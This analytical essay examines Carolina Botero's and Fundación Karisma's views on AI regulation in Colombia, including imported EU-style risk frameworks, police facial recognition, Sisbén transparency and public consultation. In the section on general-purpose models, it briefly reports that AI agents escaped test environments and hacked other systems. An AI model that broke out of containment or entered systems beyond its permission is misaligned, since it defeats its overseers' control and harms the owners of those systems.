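# Carolina Botero on AI regulation in Latin America and the limits of imported frameworks

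## Who Carolina Botero is and the debate she entered

Carolina Botero is a Colombian lawyer, researcher and newspaper columnist who works on human rights and digital technology. From 2014 until early 2024 she directed Fundación Karisma, a Colombian civil society organisation in the same field, and while there she began to argue publicly about how Colombia and the rest of Latin America should regulate artificial intelligence. She thinks governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than AI in general, that the rules should comply with human rights law, and that the public should help draft them. She also thinks that countries that import most of their technology have problems of their own, which a law written for countries that export it may miss.

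Colombia is a good place to test these views. Since 2023, its Congress has received a series of general AI bills, several of them similar in design to the European Union's AI law, but has passed none of them.

Botero came to AI through copyright. The Carnegie Endowment, the Washington think tank that later published her work on AI, describes her on its page *Carolina Botero* first as an advocate for the right to access knowledge and then as a lawyer. Access to knowledge is the field concerned with who may read, copy and reuse existing works, and on what terms. She holds master's degrees in international law and cooperation from Brussels and in business and contract law from Barcelona. She also sat on the board of Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences for creative work, and on a UNESCO advisory committee on open science.

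Botero recounts the organisation's history in her farewell letter as director, printed in its annual report for 2023 (Fundación Karisma, 2024). She counts herself among the founders but gives her father, Héctor Botero, most of the credit for starting it. When she took over from him in 2014, Karisma was a small local group concerned with technology in education. She turned it towards digital rights: privacy, freedom of expression, and later state surveillance, digital identity and automated decisions. A colleague who introduced her at an award ceremony in 2024 said Karisma had grown from three people to thirty.

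The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, held that ceremony and gave her one of its three annual awards, for her work on digital human rights in Latin America. In its announcement, EFF (2024) also mentioned her regular opinion columns in the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador* and news site *La Silla Vacía*. Her acceptance speech, for which EFF (2024) kept the live captions, was not about AI, but it helps to explain how she works. She described years of unpublicised contact with Colombian officials, and credited that work with keeping large amounts of data about conflict victims and health-system users off the internet. She also recalled that people had called her a terrorist for opposing copyright measures, and said that she had put her anger to use.

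### Her own statements and Karisma's

Botero makes her case on AI in short pieces, most of them in Spanish. An early one is the slide deck *Inteligencia Artificial, retos de la regulación* (Botero, 2022), dated 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The slides discuss software that spots epidemics early, an illustrator whose style a model had learned to imitate, fake pornography, and facial recognition in public places. She asks whether copyright law solves the illustrator's problem and whether criminal law solves the problem of fake pornography. Her newspaper columns cover some of the same topics, and the slides link to one on manipulated pornography as a form of violence against women.

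In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published her English-language article on copyright as a legal risk for Latin American researchers who work with AI. On 9 May she joined other authors from the same project for an online panel, also in English, on AI governance in the countries where most of the world's people live. In March 2025 she addressed a Colombian audience again, in Bogotá, at the Mesa Multiactor, a forum on AI regulation that brings together officials, companies, unions, academics and civil society. The programme, Universidad de los Andes' *8ª Sesión Mesa Multiactor para la Regulación de la IA en Colombia*, lists her for a twenty-minute slot as an adviser to Karisma's directors.

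The documents do not always separate Botero's views from Karisma's. The 2022 slides carry only her name, but at the decisive point she writes "En Karisma creemos" ("at Karisma we believe"), so the position there is plainly both hers and the organisation's. On 1 December 2023, an unnamed speaker testified on Karisma's behalf to a committee of the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of Congress (Fundación Karisma, 2023). Botero was still director, but Karisma was already testing how it would run without her. In her letter, she thanks Juan Diego Castañeda for leading a pilot in the last months before the handover, and he signed a court submission on generative AI as acting director (Castañeda, de Brigard and colleagues, 2024). The testimony is therefore good evidence of what Karisma thought under her directorship, but weaker evidence of what Botero herself would have said.

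Fundación Karisma announced that María Catalina Moreno and Castañeda would direct it jointly from 1 February 2024, and Botero became their adviser. Some biographies are out of date; Creative Commons' *Carolina Botero* still presents her as chief executive. Because an adviser is not responsible for every letter an organisation sends, it makes sense from that date to credit Karisma's statements to Karisma and whoever signed with it, and to credit Botero only with what she wrote or said herself. She is also not Beatriz Botero Arcila, who wrote a 2024 guide to the Colombian bills, *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Botero Arcila).

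### The European law and the ethics principles

The EU AI Act has shaped the Colombian debate, as have the lists of ethical principles that foreign governments and international bodies began to publish some years earlier.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems more by their purpose than by how they work. It bans a few uses. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia*, gives as examples subliminal manipulation and the scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. High-risk uses, in areas such as health, education and employment, are legal only under strict conditions. A third group is subject to transparency rules. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and AI-generated images, video, audio and text must be labelled. The law places almost no duties on most other software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, large systems that can serve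 many purposes and so do not fit a scheme based on use.

For high-risk systems, the law also divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must document it, manage its risks and demonstrate that it complies. The deployer, such as a hospital or employer, is responsible mainly for how it uses the system, including human oversight and monitoring. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, emphasizes this division because providers in Colombia are so often foreign companies.

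The European law treats a facial recognition program that unlocks its owner's phone very differently from one that picks faces out of a crowd, though the two may share most of their code. Botero drew much the same contrast in her 2022 slides. She accepted facial recognition for confirming a person's identity, in online commerce for example, and presented the call for a moratorium on it in public surveillance. Her disagreement with supporters of European-style laws is therefore narrower than it may look. Both sides classify AI systems by use, but they disagree about whether one general statute can do this for every sector at once.

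The EU gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, and Colombians were discussing it the same year. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Cuarta Mesa Multiactor* (2025) records a session of the forum on the new law and a bill then before the Colombian Congress. The Act came into force in 2024 but applies in stages, and the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Colombian legislators therefore have almost no enforcement record to learn from for the part of the model they have borrowed most heavily.

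AI ethics principles are much simpler. They list the qualities a good system should have. In a typical list from Botero's slides, AI should at a minimum be explainable, fair, robust, transparent and designed with privacy in mind. UNESCO and the Colombian government have both issued principles of this kind. In its 2023 testimony, Karisma classed them as soft law, meaning guidelines that no court can enforce directly. For example, the Colombian state uses a system called Sisbén to sort people into groups that determine their access to social programmes, and a mistake in it can cause a family to lose its support. Under a principle of explainability, the officials who run Sisbén should be able to account for its results, but the principle does not give the family a right to an explanation, a deadline for getting one, or an authority to complain to.

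### Colombian policy and bills since 2021

The government of Iván Duque, in office from 2018 to 2022, chose AI policies that created no legal duties. It issued an ethical framework for AI in 2021, and that October it launched a mission of experts to draw up an AI roadmap. The Misión de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial (2022) finished in July 2022, a month before Duque left office, with three projects and a set of recommendations. Botero later complained in *El Espectador* that neither Duque's government nor that of his successor, Gustavo Petro, had properly evaluated its AI policies or consulted the public on them.

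The debate moved to Congress under Petro. Chamber bill 200 of 2023 sought to define AI, regulate it and limit its use. Its sponsors presented it as a statutory law, a form Colombia reserves for matters such as fundamental rights. Statutory laws need an absolute majority, and the Constitutional Court reviews them before they take effect. Karisma told the Chamber that this bill was unworkable. Chamber bill 154 of 2024 was also a statutory bill to define and regulate AI, but its title included human rights standards. The Cámara de Representantes (2024) called a public hearing on it. Neither bill became law.

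Meanwhile, the executive was preparing a national AI policy. In 2024, Fundación Karisma and seven other signatories, including a press freedom foundation and a research centre at the Universidad del Rosario, asked for more time to comment on the draft. CONPES, the national council for economic and social policy, approved the final text in February 2025 as document 4144. A CONPES document commits ministries to actions and budgets but cannot ban uses of AI or impose fines on companies, so pressure for a statute remained.

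The ministers of science and of information technology brought the government's own bill to Congress on 7 May 2025. It had four levels of risk: prohibited, high, limited and low. The official statement, which Ámbito Jurídico's *Para regular y desarrollar la tecnología en el país* (2025) reproduces, listed the bill's models as the OECD, UNESCO, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Argentina and Chile. This appears to be the bill the Senate numbered 442. The rapporteurs completed their *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley No 442* (Senado de la República, 2025) on 16 June, with only days left in the session, and the bill lapsed.

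The Ministry of Science tried again in the next session with a text that merged more than thirteen initiatives and went before both houses as Senate bill 043 and Chamber bill 324 of 2025. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026) compares it to a traffic light. Red covered manipulation, social scoring and live facial recognition in public, with an exception for facial recognition in urgent cases authorised by a judge. Yellow covered uses such as hiring, state subsidies and police investigations, all under close supervision. Green covered everything else and required little more than telling people that they were dealing with AI. A new authority led by the Ministry of Science would have overseen the system.

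In September 2025, Petro attached a message of urgency to the main AI bill, which is supposed to speed its passage. By December, a senator from his coalition was speaking of consensus. The following March, the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial sent Congress its proposals article by article. In the covering letter, included in *Intervención ciudadana colectiva de la Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor* (2026), it counted 28 pending bills that touched on AI. The technology industry's association wanted the main bill shelved, arguing that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. The bill lapsed without a debate or a vote when its legal deadline passed on 19 June 2026.

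Petro's term ended that August and Abelardo de la Espriella succeeded him. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) placed AI regulation on the new government's agenda, with Congress responsible for the discussion. Congress already had new bills. Revista Raya found at least three general proposals within a month of the June deadline; Lozano, who also wrote that article, mentioned two in October. Chamber bill 025 of 2026, from the congressional caucus of Petro's party, has drawn the most comment. It again sorts systems by risk and makes the Ministry of Science the national authority, this time with power to update the list of high-risk uses by administrative act. Arias Rivera thinks it copies the European design without the institutions that make the design work.

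In early October 2026, Colombia still had no general AI law. Its 2012 data protection statute and ordinary copyright rules apply to AI, but Karisma told Congress in 2023 that neither was ready to deal with it.

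## Why rules written elsewhere may not fit

In November 2022, Botero treated AI as a tool rather than an end in itself, and she advised legislators to start with a problem and consider AI later. She wrote in her slides that regulation makes sense where people face concrete situations that call for rules. Her examples included digital violence, state surveillance, and copyright in a world where anyone can copy anything. For each, she would first ask how technology has changed the situation, with or without AI, and only then what new difficulties AI brings.

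Botero discussed manipulated pornography in the same slides. Legislators who start from AI might require a label on synthetic images, which does very little for the woman in the picture. If they start from digital violence instead, they will notice that publishing a real intimate photograph without consent does much the same harm. They can then write one rule that covers both and still works when the software changes. But Congress has to repeat the exercise for every problem, and a danger that nobody has listed gets no rule.

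Botero did not mention the EU AI Act in the slides, and she appears never to have taken a public position on it. She came closest in her *El Espectador* column on Colombia's own AI policies. According to an English summary by infojustice, she suggested that if other countries' strategies had also lacked local participation, the region's model might need review. In December 2023, while Botero was its director, Karisma gave Congress a fuller argument that foreign rules fit Colombia badly.

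### Karisma's case against bill 200

Fundación Karisma first objected to the definition of AI in Chamber bill 200, which was so broad that it covered pocket calculators, though Karisma said the legislators obviously did not plan to regulate those. It blamed the term itself, which it considered more a marketing and press term than a computer science one. People use it for software that recommends videos, matches fingerprints, predicts crime, plans routes for Uber drivers, sorts families in Sisbén or writes text on request. Karisma thought a single law could not regulate all of these properly and might create a false sense of safety. It did not think a better definition would help, because experts do not agree on one. It wanted Congress to write rules for particular uses instead.

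A vague definition of AI does little damage if few duties depend on it. Under a law like the EU AI Act, a calculator could count as AI and its maker would still have no duties, because the heavy ones apply only to listed uses. Bill 200 did not limit its duties in this way. Botero Arcila, a law professor in Paris, reports that they fell on anyone, Colombian or foreign, who designed, operated or implemented an AI project for use in Colombia. They would have had to grade the project's risk, adopt risk and ethics manuals, commission audits and check its effect on human rights. She could not tell how they were supposed to grade the risk, or whether a low grade would reduce the work. By her reading, the bill covered a student who ran an automated data analysis in private.

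Botero Arcila therefore agreed with Karisma that the bill covered far too much. Karisma concluded that Congress should not attempt a single law, but Botero Arcila thought Congress could fix the bill by picking out the sectors where AI seriously threatens rights, such as justice, public security, education and health, and confining the heavier duties to them. She was happy for those duties to follow international practice, including UNESCO's recommendations. Karisma feared a law that would fail to protect people, while Botero Arcila feared one that would burden a young industry in a country with few reported AI incidents. The low count is weak evidence, though, because people whom an algorithm has misjudged often have no way of knowing it and so cannot report it.

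Karisma's criticism of the bill's foreign models was narrower than its criticism of the definition. It said the bill relied heavily on Western regulation and imitated its risk categories and emphasis on human rights, which Karisma called "un buen punto de partida" (a good starting point). But it thought the bill failed to address Colombia's place in the AI supply chain. Colombia builds some AI systems but mostly buys ones developed by foreign companies. It also supplies those companies with cheap outsourced labour from people in insecure jobs who label training data and moderate social media posts. Karisma wanted a Colombian law to also address how to stop foreign systems from making existing problems worse, and how to secure decent conditions for these workers without deepening the country's dependence on foreign technology.

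The point about workers is valid. A law modelled on Europe's gives duties to the providers and deployers of AI systems, mostly for the benefit of the people the systems are used on. A data labeller in Bogotá belongs to none of these groups. But that doesn't mean an AI law should fill the gap. By Botero's own method, the concrete problem is insecure work, which may be a matter for labour law.

The bill explicitly applied to foreign companies, so Karisma overstated its case slightly when it said the bill neglected foreign systems. But the bill did not specify how a Colombian authority would make a company in California or Spain comply.

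Other Latin American countries also borrow AI rules from elsewhere. In *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism*, Smart (2025) mapped 77 AI bills and laws in eleven Latin American countries and studied those of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru closely. He found that many Argentine bills repeated the structure and language of the EU AI Act or UNESCO's recommendation without adapting them to local institutions, which he calls "regulatory mimicry". In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) found that the European law had visibly shaped most of the region's bills. Neither could show that copied rules work badly, because almost none had come into force. Peru had passed a general law in 2023, but Levy Daniel describes it as a declaration with no concrete measures.

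### Police facial recognition

Karisma's main example of a foreign system was the facial recognition software the National Police had bought. Karisma warned that software from the global north was more likely to misidentify women and people from racial minorities, but it gave no error rate for Colombia.

The police contracted for one such tool, ABIS, in 2017. It combines face, palm and fingerprint recognition. According to García's *En manos de tres multinacionales están la identificación por biometría* (2026), the contract went to a consortium, which subcontracted the technology to Herta of Spain and Idemia of France. Fundación Karisma's *Chécheres, juguetes y armas*, an undated inventory of police technology that cites sources from 2023, describes how officers use ABIS. They compare a picture of a face, from any source, with the national civil registry's records. Matches become less reliable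 if the picture is dark or the person wears a cap or mask.

In Medellín the police do something different. There, 80 cameras running Herta's software compare passers-by with a list of about 19,000 people.

The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Botero Arcila mentions the ban but not the exceptions. The Colombian government's traffic-light bill of 2025 had a similar ban, with exceptions that a judge could grant. If Congress had adopted either version, Medellín's permanent network would probably have been illegal, or the police would at least have had to seek an order for each search. That would have made the law much clearer. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2025) records no legislation dedicated to AI in criminal proceedings.

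ABIS is a harder case because a ban on live recognition does not cover searches that officers run later on stored pictures. The European law classes such searches as high-risk and allows them under conditions, one of which is that the provider documents the system's accuracy. In Colombia, the authority would first have to establish whether the provider was the consortium, Herta or Idemia, and then obtain the documents from abroad. Even complete documents might be of little use if the company had tested its software mainly on European faces.

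Sources also differ on who is on Medellín's list of 19,000 people. The Oxford Institute describes them as having current arrest warrants, while Biometric Update's *Governments, vendors less skittish about promoting facial recognition sales* adds people who could help the police look for criminals, which might include witnesses. Labeling the system high-risk does not settle which description is right or whether witnesses should be on the list. Someone has to check, but Karisma told Congress that the Procuraduría, the office that oversees public officials, was responsible for supervising how public bodies handle personal data and had never used that power.

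The most recent case is Clearview AI, a US company whose software compares a face with pictures from the internet. According to Herrera Durán (2026) in *Clearview AI*, the company has gathered more than 100 billion images without consent since 2017. In June 2026 the US embassy in Bogotá was preparing to buy two one-year licences, for fifteen users in all, and donate them to the Colombian police. According to Biometric Update's *State Department moves to buy Clearview AI licenses for Colombia police*, the purchase documents do not specify which investigations the software is for and bind the supplier to confidentiality. In December Herrera Durán (2026) revealed the police's contracts for the tool in *La Policía usa Clearview AI, herramienta multada por violar normas de protección*. Several countries have fined the company over the tool.

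In this case, a faithful copy of the European law might have helped more than Karisma's argument implies, because that law also bans systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. But donated software creates a problem that the European drafters had less reason to consider. When a foreign embassy buys software for a police force, the embassy sets the terms of the contract, whereas police buying their own could insist on error rates and audits.

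These open questions help to explain the call for a moratorium in Botero's slides. She wrote that facial recognition in public places makes mass surveillance easier, is very intrusive, happens without consent, and affects privacy and freedom of association. The moratorium would stop its use until there was more information and a set of rules. She wrote "Se pide la moratoria" (roughly, "there is a call for a moratorium"), which leaves unclear who is calling for it, although she gave no sign of disagreeing. A moratorium would make the police wait until the state had sorted out supervision, whereas a high-risk label would let them go ahead once they had met the conditions, including conditions that nobody is equipped to check.

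In its more detailed inventory, Karisma says it would prefer the civil registry to hold no facial records. If the registry keeps them, Karisma wants court authorisation for each identification, independent evidence of reliability, and a ban on mass surveillance and profiling. It also wants the police to notify people they identify, giving the time, place, reason and picture, and how reliable the match was. No risk category automatically includes this notification requirement, which would do a good deal to correct the shortage of reported incidents.

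A moratorium on facial recognition would also deprive police of a tool that has helped them identify suspects and victims. The Oxford Institute describes a five-day trial of Clearview in March 2024, in which investigators from Colombia and nine other countries used it in online child exploitation cases. In three days they identified 29 offenders and 110 victims, and at least 51 victims had been rescued by June. In Bogotá, police tried another company's software on 20 cameras in the TransMilenio bus system and arrested six people in two weeks, one of them for homicide. The institute doesn't report the number of false matches in either trial, so it is hard to say how much the trials harmed other people.

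A moratorium on surveillance in public places would have stopped the bus trial but not the child exploitation investigators, who were working from images already in their files. A ban on facial recognition itself would have stopped both. This difference is probably the best argument for Botero's habit of starting with how a technology is used, although it does not answer the objection to how Clearview obtained its pictures.

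### The advantages of common rules

If a small country writes its own rules, foreign companies may ignore them. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) argues for harmonised rules across Latin America, which would stop companies from choosing the laxest country and give the region a stronger voice in global debates.

The European version of this argument relies on the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because companies apply them everywhere or other states copy them. If a company has prepared a technical file for the European authorities, sending the same file to Bogotá costs it almost nothing. If Colombia requires its own document instead, the company has a reason to delay or leave the market. Copying EU rules is therefore one possible answer to Karisma's question about how Colombia can control systems it did not build.

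The effect is much weaker for bans on particular uses. A company may well ship the same documented product to every customer, but it has no reason to tell police in Medellín to follow a rule that binds police in Madrid. The EU AI Act does not generally cover exports, so Herta can sell Colombia software for a use that the law largely forbids in the EU. Colombia therefore needs its own rule for public surveillance, even if it takes the wording from Europe.

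Common rules could also come from within Latin America. Pomares, in *AI Governance in Latin America*, thinks regional coordination is probably the only realistic way for the region to gain a voice, though she concedes that the crisis in the Mercosur trade bloc is a bad sign. She also doubts that the European approach can work in countries without the EU's dense network of institutions. Levy Daniel points to another obstacle to coordination. When she wrote, Brazil's government seemed to favour regulation, while Argentina's was advertising the lack of it to investors. Latin America has no standard of its own for now, which makes the European one attractive almost by default.

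Colombian defenders of the risk-based approach ask for much the same things as its critics. In *Hacia una regulación ética y sostenible de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Vargas-Chaves (2025) called the government's May 2025 bill a valuable milestone and counted its risk-based approach among its strengths. He thought the bill's success depended on clearer definitions, adequate funding, capable institutions and adaptation to Colombian conditions. Brookings makes a similar point about the whole region, where many governments lack the expertise to audit AI systems. A law on particular uses would also need auditors, but in fewer places at first.

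The EU's postponement of its own high-risk rules also affects the case for copying them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the duties were due to apply. The existing ban on live facial recognition remains in force, but searches of stored pictures, like those the Colombian police run with ABIS, fall under the postponed rules.

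The delay weakens the case for copying the EU's risk categories quickly, but it does not discredit the categories, which the EU has kept. If Colombia's Congress had adopted the original dates, local companies might have had to meet the duties before European companies did. Until the new dates arrive, many foreign suppliers will have no finished European compliance file to send to Colombia.

### General-purpose models and loss of control

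Regulating by use also has a discouraging record in the region. Smart found that Argentina's scattered bills risked overlaps, inconsistencies and gaps, and that many bills in Chile simply created or increased criminal penalties. One of the Chilean bills would make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in any crime. That bill hardly reflects Botero's approach, since it treats the tool as the offence, and her slides question whether criminal law is the right response even to fake pornography. But legislators who work problem by problem tend to choose the problems in the news, and punishment is the easiest response to legislate. General laws can also go wrong. When Brazil's Congress merged its proposals into one large bill, Smart writes, it dropped or weakened several protections for the people affected, including the right to contest automated decisions.

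General-purpose models are a more serious difficulty. The same model can help a pupil with an essay, screen job applicants and write software. A fault in it may appear in all three uses, and the school, the employer and the software company are each badly placed to find it. Rules for education or hiring would apply to these customers but not to the developer. In its testimony, Karisma raised the risk that ChatGPT and Midjourney produce biased material because their training data comes from elsewhere. But its list of uses that urgently needed rules, which it did not present as complete, covered public-sector decisions, surveillance, research and the workplace, and included nothing specific to the companies that make such models.

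Pomares thinks Latin America will not produce many large models, so it should concentrate on adopting AI and building applications, and much of the European framework is less relevant to it. This is sensible advice about spending but a less convincing argument about regulation, because a country that imports its models depends more heavily on someone else having inspected them. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models in August 2026, according to an article The Next Web published that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Colombia could not easily build the capacity to do such evaluations itself, but it could use the Commission's findings.

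Karisma's ranking of dangers has held up less well than the rest of its testimony. In 2023 it told Congress that the most pressing dangers in Colombia were economic insecurity, a more punitive state and inequality, not existential ones like the runaway AIs of science fiction. By late 2026, runaway AI was no longer only science fiction. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

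The ranking is still defensible as a guide to what Colombia's Congress should do first, because Congress can decide what the police do with cameras in Medellín but has very little influence over how an American company tests its models. But these incidents are a problem for regulating only by use, because the agents broke into other systems during testing, before any customer had used them. If one of them had got into a Colombian company's servers, the company could have used ordinary computer crime law, but only after the break-in.

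## Human rights, ethics principles and public participation

In the same 2022 slides, Botero called for AI regulation to meet the human rights standards of legality, necessity and proportionality. She also wanted broad participation to bring in society's many interests and seek a balance between them. She mentioned ethics separately, as a way to help AI developers with the challenges they face.

### Ethics principles and legal duties

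Botero therefore gave ethics a limited role. A principle like fairness can guide the hundreds of choices a developer makes that no statute will list, such as which records to leave out of a training set. A human right, by contrast, places a duty on the state that a person can ask a judge to enforce, whatever the developer intended.

When the Colombian government consulted the public on its ethical framework for AI, a regional organisation told it that ethical recommendations differ from legal duties, which bind states and others involved in an AI system's life cycle. Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) quotes the organisation in her study of the consultations. Karisma published the study and Botero reviewed it. Academics interviewed for the study could not tell whether the government's AI drafts created new obligations or, if they did, for whom.

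The framework seems to have changed little at first. Camacho Gutiérrez asked people in the private sector whether such documents had affected their work, including projects with public bodies, and they said the framework's publication had neither interested nor worried them. Several were already discussing the ethics of algorithms on their own initiative. Other interviewees named public-sector tools, among them BETO, Sofía and Océano, and complained that nobody had published how these tools worked, although the framework called for transparency. She interviewed only a dozen people, soon after the final text came out, so this is weak evidence about its long-term effect. Still, the state could have followed its own principles without waiting for companies.

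Ethics codes are quicker to issue than laws. The government published a draft of its framework in August 2020 and the final version fourteen months later, whereas Congress has yet to pass a general AI law. Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda (2026), in *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, argue that statutes alone cannot keep pace with the technology. They propose a framework law combined with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), periodic reviews and independent audits. Botero could probably accept most of this, since audits and trials can support a rule about one use as easily as a general law. But an ethics code cannot authorise the state to restrict anyone's rights, because the three-part test requires a law for that.

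### The three-part test and Sisbén

When a state restricts a right, the restriction must pass all three parts of the test. Legality means that a published law allows the restriction and is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will act. Necessity means that the restriction serves a legitimate aim and no milder measure would achieve it about as well. Proportionality means that the gain outweighs the harm to the right, so even a necessary restriction can fail.

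Botero's slides list the three parts without applying them to a case. Sisbén can illustrate them, although the reasoning here is not hers. In its 2023 testimony, Fundación Karisma named Sisbén as an automated decision system and asked for explainability standards. In August 2025, after Botero had stepped down, Karisma's *Comentarios* on a draft government directive about algorithmic transparency gave more detail. Sisbén sorts people into four groups, A to D. The National Planning Department designs and runs the system, controls the database and keeps the classification algorithm secret.

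Suppose a household moves from group B to group C after a new survey and loses a benefit. The test is hard to apply to the loss itself, because a state may direct aid to the poorest and nobody has a right to every programme. But the state has restricted the family's privacy by collecting facts about its home and income, and it has restricted the right of access to public information by withholding the algorithm.

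The secrecy would satisfy legality only if the department could point to a law that lets it withhold the algorithm. On necessity, the department might argue that people would tailor their survey answers if they knew what counted. Protecting money meant for the poor is a legitimate aim, but there are milder ways to do it. The department could tell the family which recorded facts moved them to group C and let them correct any errors, without publishing the weight of every answer. Total secrecy would therefore probably fail on necessity. Secrecy about the exact weights might pass, and a judge would then have to compare the cheating it prevents with the mistakes it hides.

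The privacy restriction requires the same exercise for each survey question. If a question barely affects the classification, the department has little reason to ask it.

In ruling T-067 of 2025, which Karisma quotes, Colombia's Constitutional Court distinguished perfect transparency, meaning complete knowledge of a system's rules and how its makers created it, from meaningful transparency, meaning enough knowledge to assess the algorithm. The court wrote that people do not necessarily need all the information, but they need enough to understand the system behind a public decision.

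This also partly answers a commercial objection. A September 2025 talk, summarised by Universidad Externado de Colombia (2025), raised the concern that transparency duties might expose companies' trade secrets, including source code, and eventually drive suppliers out of Colombia. For Sisbén, the speaker proposed explaining to people exactly what concerns them without handing over all the source code, which is close to the result of the test above. Karisma wanted the directive to limit copyright protection to requests for source code, so that officials could not use that protection to avoid their other duties.

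They may still disagree about who is entitled to an explanation. The draft directive promised one to citizens affected by a system, and Karisma objected that this left out journalists and citizen watchdogs. I think Karisma has the stronger argument, because a family can check its own record but cannot see whether Sisbén regularly misjudges rural households, for example.

The test also needs somebody competent to apply it. In 2025 Karisma proposed using institutions and duties that already exist. It wanted the directive to restate what the laws on transparency and petitions already require. It also suggested that the Ministerio Público, the group of public watchdogs that includes the ombudsman, accompany the process, and that the Constitutional Court hold technical sessions where officials would make direct commitments. Involving the Ministerio Público is not very reassuring, because it also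 includes the Procuraduría, whose inaction on personal data Karisma had already criticised. The courts are more promising, because Colombian judges already weigh rights against public aims and anyone can bring them a *tutela*, a fast constitutional claim.

But a judge can weigh only the evidence the parties present, and a family with no information about the algorithm can present very little. This is a good reason for Fundación Karisma's demand that agencies assess a system's impact at every stage, from design to retirement. The draft said that agencies "podrán adoptar" (may adopt) such safeguards, but Karisma wanted them to be mandatory. It otherwise thought the draft complete and potentially useful, though it conceded that a directive has limited power to change how officials behave. In its undated guide *Datos y dignidad*, Karisma assigned the legislature responsibility for regulating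 data systems in social programmes and called for independent oversight of the databases.

### Precaution in public services

In a submission for a regional hearing on AI and human rights in March 2025, ARTICLE 19 and EFF (2025), two organisations that defend free expression and digital rights, derived a set of considerations from Inter-American human rights standards. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but these considerations apply from the moment a state asks whether an algorithmic system is suitable until it evaluates the results.

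Botero had made a similar point in her slides by attacking two start-up slogans, that it is better to ask forgiveness than permission and that one should break everything. In the public sector, she wrote, the priority is the exercise of rights and the provision of services, so the maxims should be the precautionary principle and "acción sin daño" (action without harm). Under the precautionary principle, officials guard against a plausible serious harm before they have proof of it. Action without harm comes from humanitarian work, where an aid project can make a conflict worse, so those who intervene are expected to look for the damage their help might do.

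For Sisbén, precaution might mean running a new algorithm alongside the old one for some months and checking the households it places in a different group before any of them loses support. Action without harm would mean also looking for damage that an accuracy test misses. For example, even if every household were classified correctly, a sick person could still have to travel for hours to correct an address. *Datos y dignidad* lists disproportionate burdens, suspicion and stigma among the things a fair system should avoid.

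The slides do not address the harm that precaution can do by keeping an old system in place when its data are out of date and poor families are missing from it. An official who delays a better algorithm for a year avoids the new system's risks but leaves other people exposed to those of the old one. Botero's wording gave the provision of public services the same priority as rights. On that reading, precaution calls for a trial with safeguards more often than a refusal, though surveillance of public places, where she presented the call for a moratorium, may be an exception.

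Even the Constitutional Court has fallen short on public participation. Camacho Gutiérrez's interviewees repeatedly mentioned Prometea, a tool announced as a way to relieve the court's backlog in selecting *tutela* cases for review. Researchers who studied it found that discussions with outside groups came only after the launch, when it was too late to ask whether the court needed the tool.

Botero's September 2026 column *La responsabilidad tampoco desaparece cuando usamos IA (parte 2)* asks what responsibility falls on someone who decides to build an AI tool into a process that affects others. The title, roughly "responsibility doesn't disappear when we use AI either", implies that this person cannot blame the software. This focus is useful for a country that imports AI, because a Colombian court can reach the hospital or ministry that chose a foreign tool even when it cannot reach the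 developer.

### How Colombia consulted the public

Botero's demand for participation rests on her assessment of Colombia's AI policies. According to Infojustice's summary of her *El Espectador* column on their deficiencies, she acknowledged that the policies had won recognition but called their development unsatisfactory. She criticised the lack of evaluations, the Duque government's failure to gather the opinions of local actors, and the Petro government's apparent wish to start from scratch. She considered the lack of public participation rooted in the local context the most important problem.

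Taken literally, the complaint about local opinions is overstated. The report by Camacho Gutiérrez, which Botero had reviewed, records at least 273 comments on the first draft of the ethical framework, and similar calls for comments on other AI documents. Camacho Gutiérrez makes a more careful criticism, which is fair on the evidence, that these consultations were badly run and had little visible effect.

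Camacho Gutiérrez compared seven AI documents with the government's own 2017 guide to public consultation. According to the guide, officials should involve the public while still defining the problem, or even earlier if they have not yet decided whether to regulate. None of the seven consultations had a published work plan, and none appeared in advance on the national portal meant to gather them in one place. The government published written replies to comments in only four cases. One participant complained that the consultation text was a scanned image, which nobody could search. Scanned text is an even bigger obstacle for blind people who use screen readers.

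The government also held six expert sessions on the ethical framework. Attendance was reported for only one, organised by a centre at Harvard University, and its detailed summary was in English. One of the dozen people Camacho Gutiérrez interviewed had taken part in that session, by closed invitation. Another interviewee dismissed the government's spreadsheets of replies with "un excel no es diálogo" (a spreadsheet is not a dialogue).

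The data protection authority handled the consultation on its privacy sandbox proposal better. It received only 17 submissions, but it sorted them by topic and type of participant, reported on its workshops, and committed to specific improvements in the text. In judging a consultation, it evidently matters more whether officials explain what they changed and why than how many comments they receive.

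Many comments on the ethical framework were about whether it suited Colombia. A health organisation wanted the country to define its own model rather than adapt international principles. Another commenter objected that a single consultant had written the draft for an international financial institution, under the supervision of officials. Colombia still gained credit in international rankings for having such documents, and none of the rankings measured how citizens had taken part in producing them. A government that wants to rise in the rankings therefore has more reason to publish a framework quickly than to find out whether anyone needs it.

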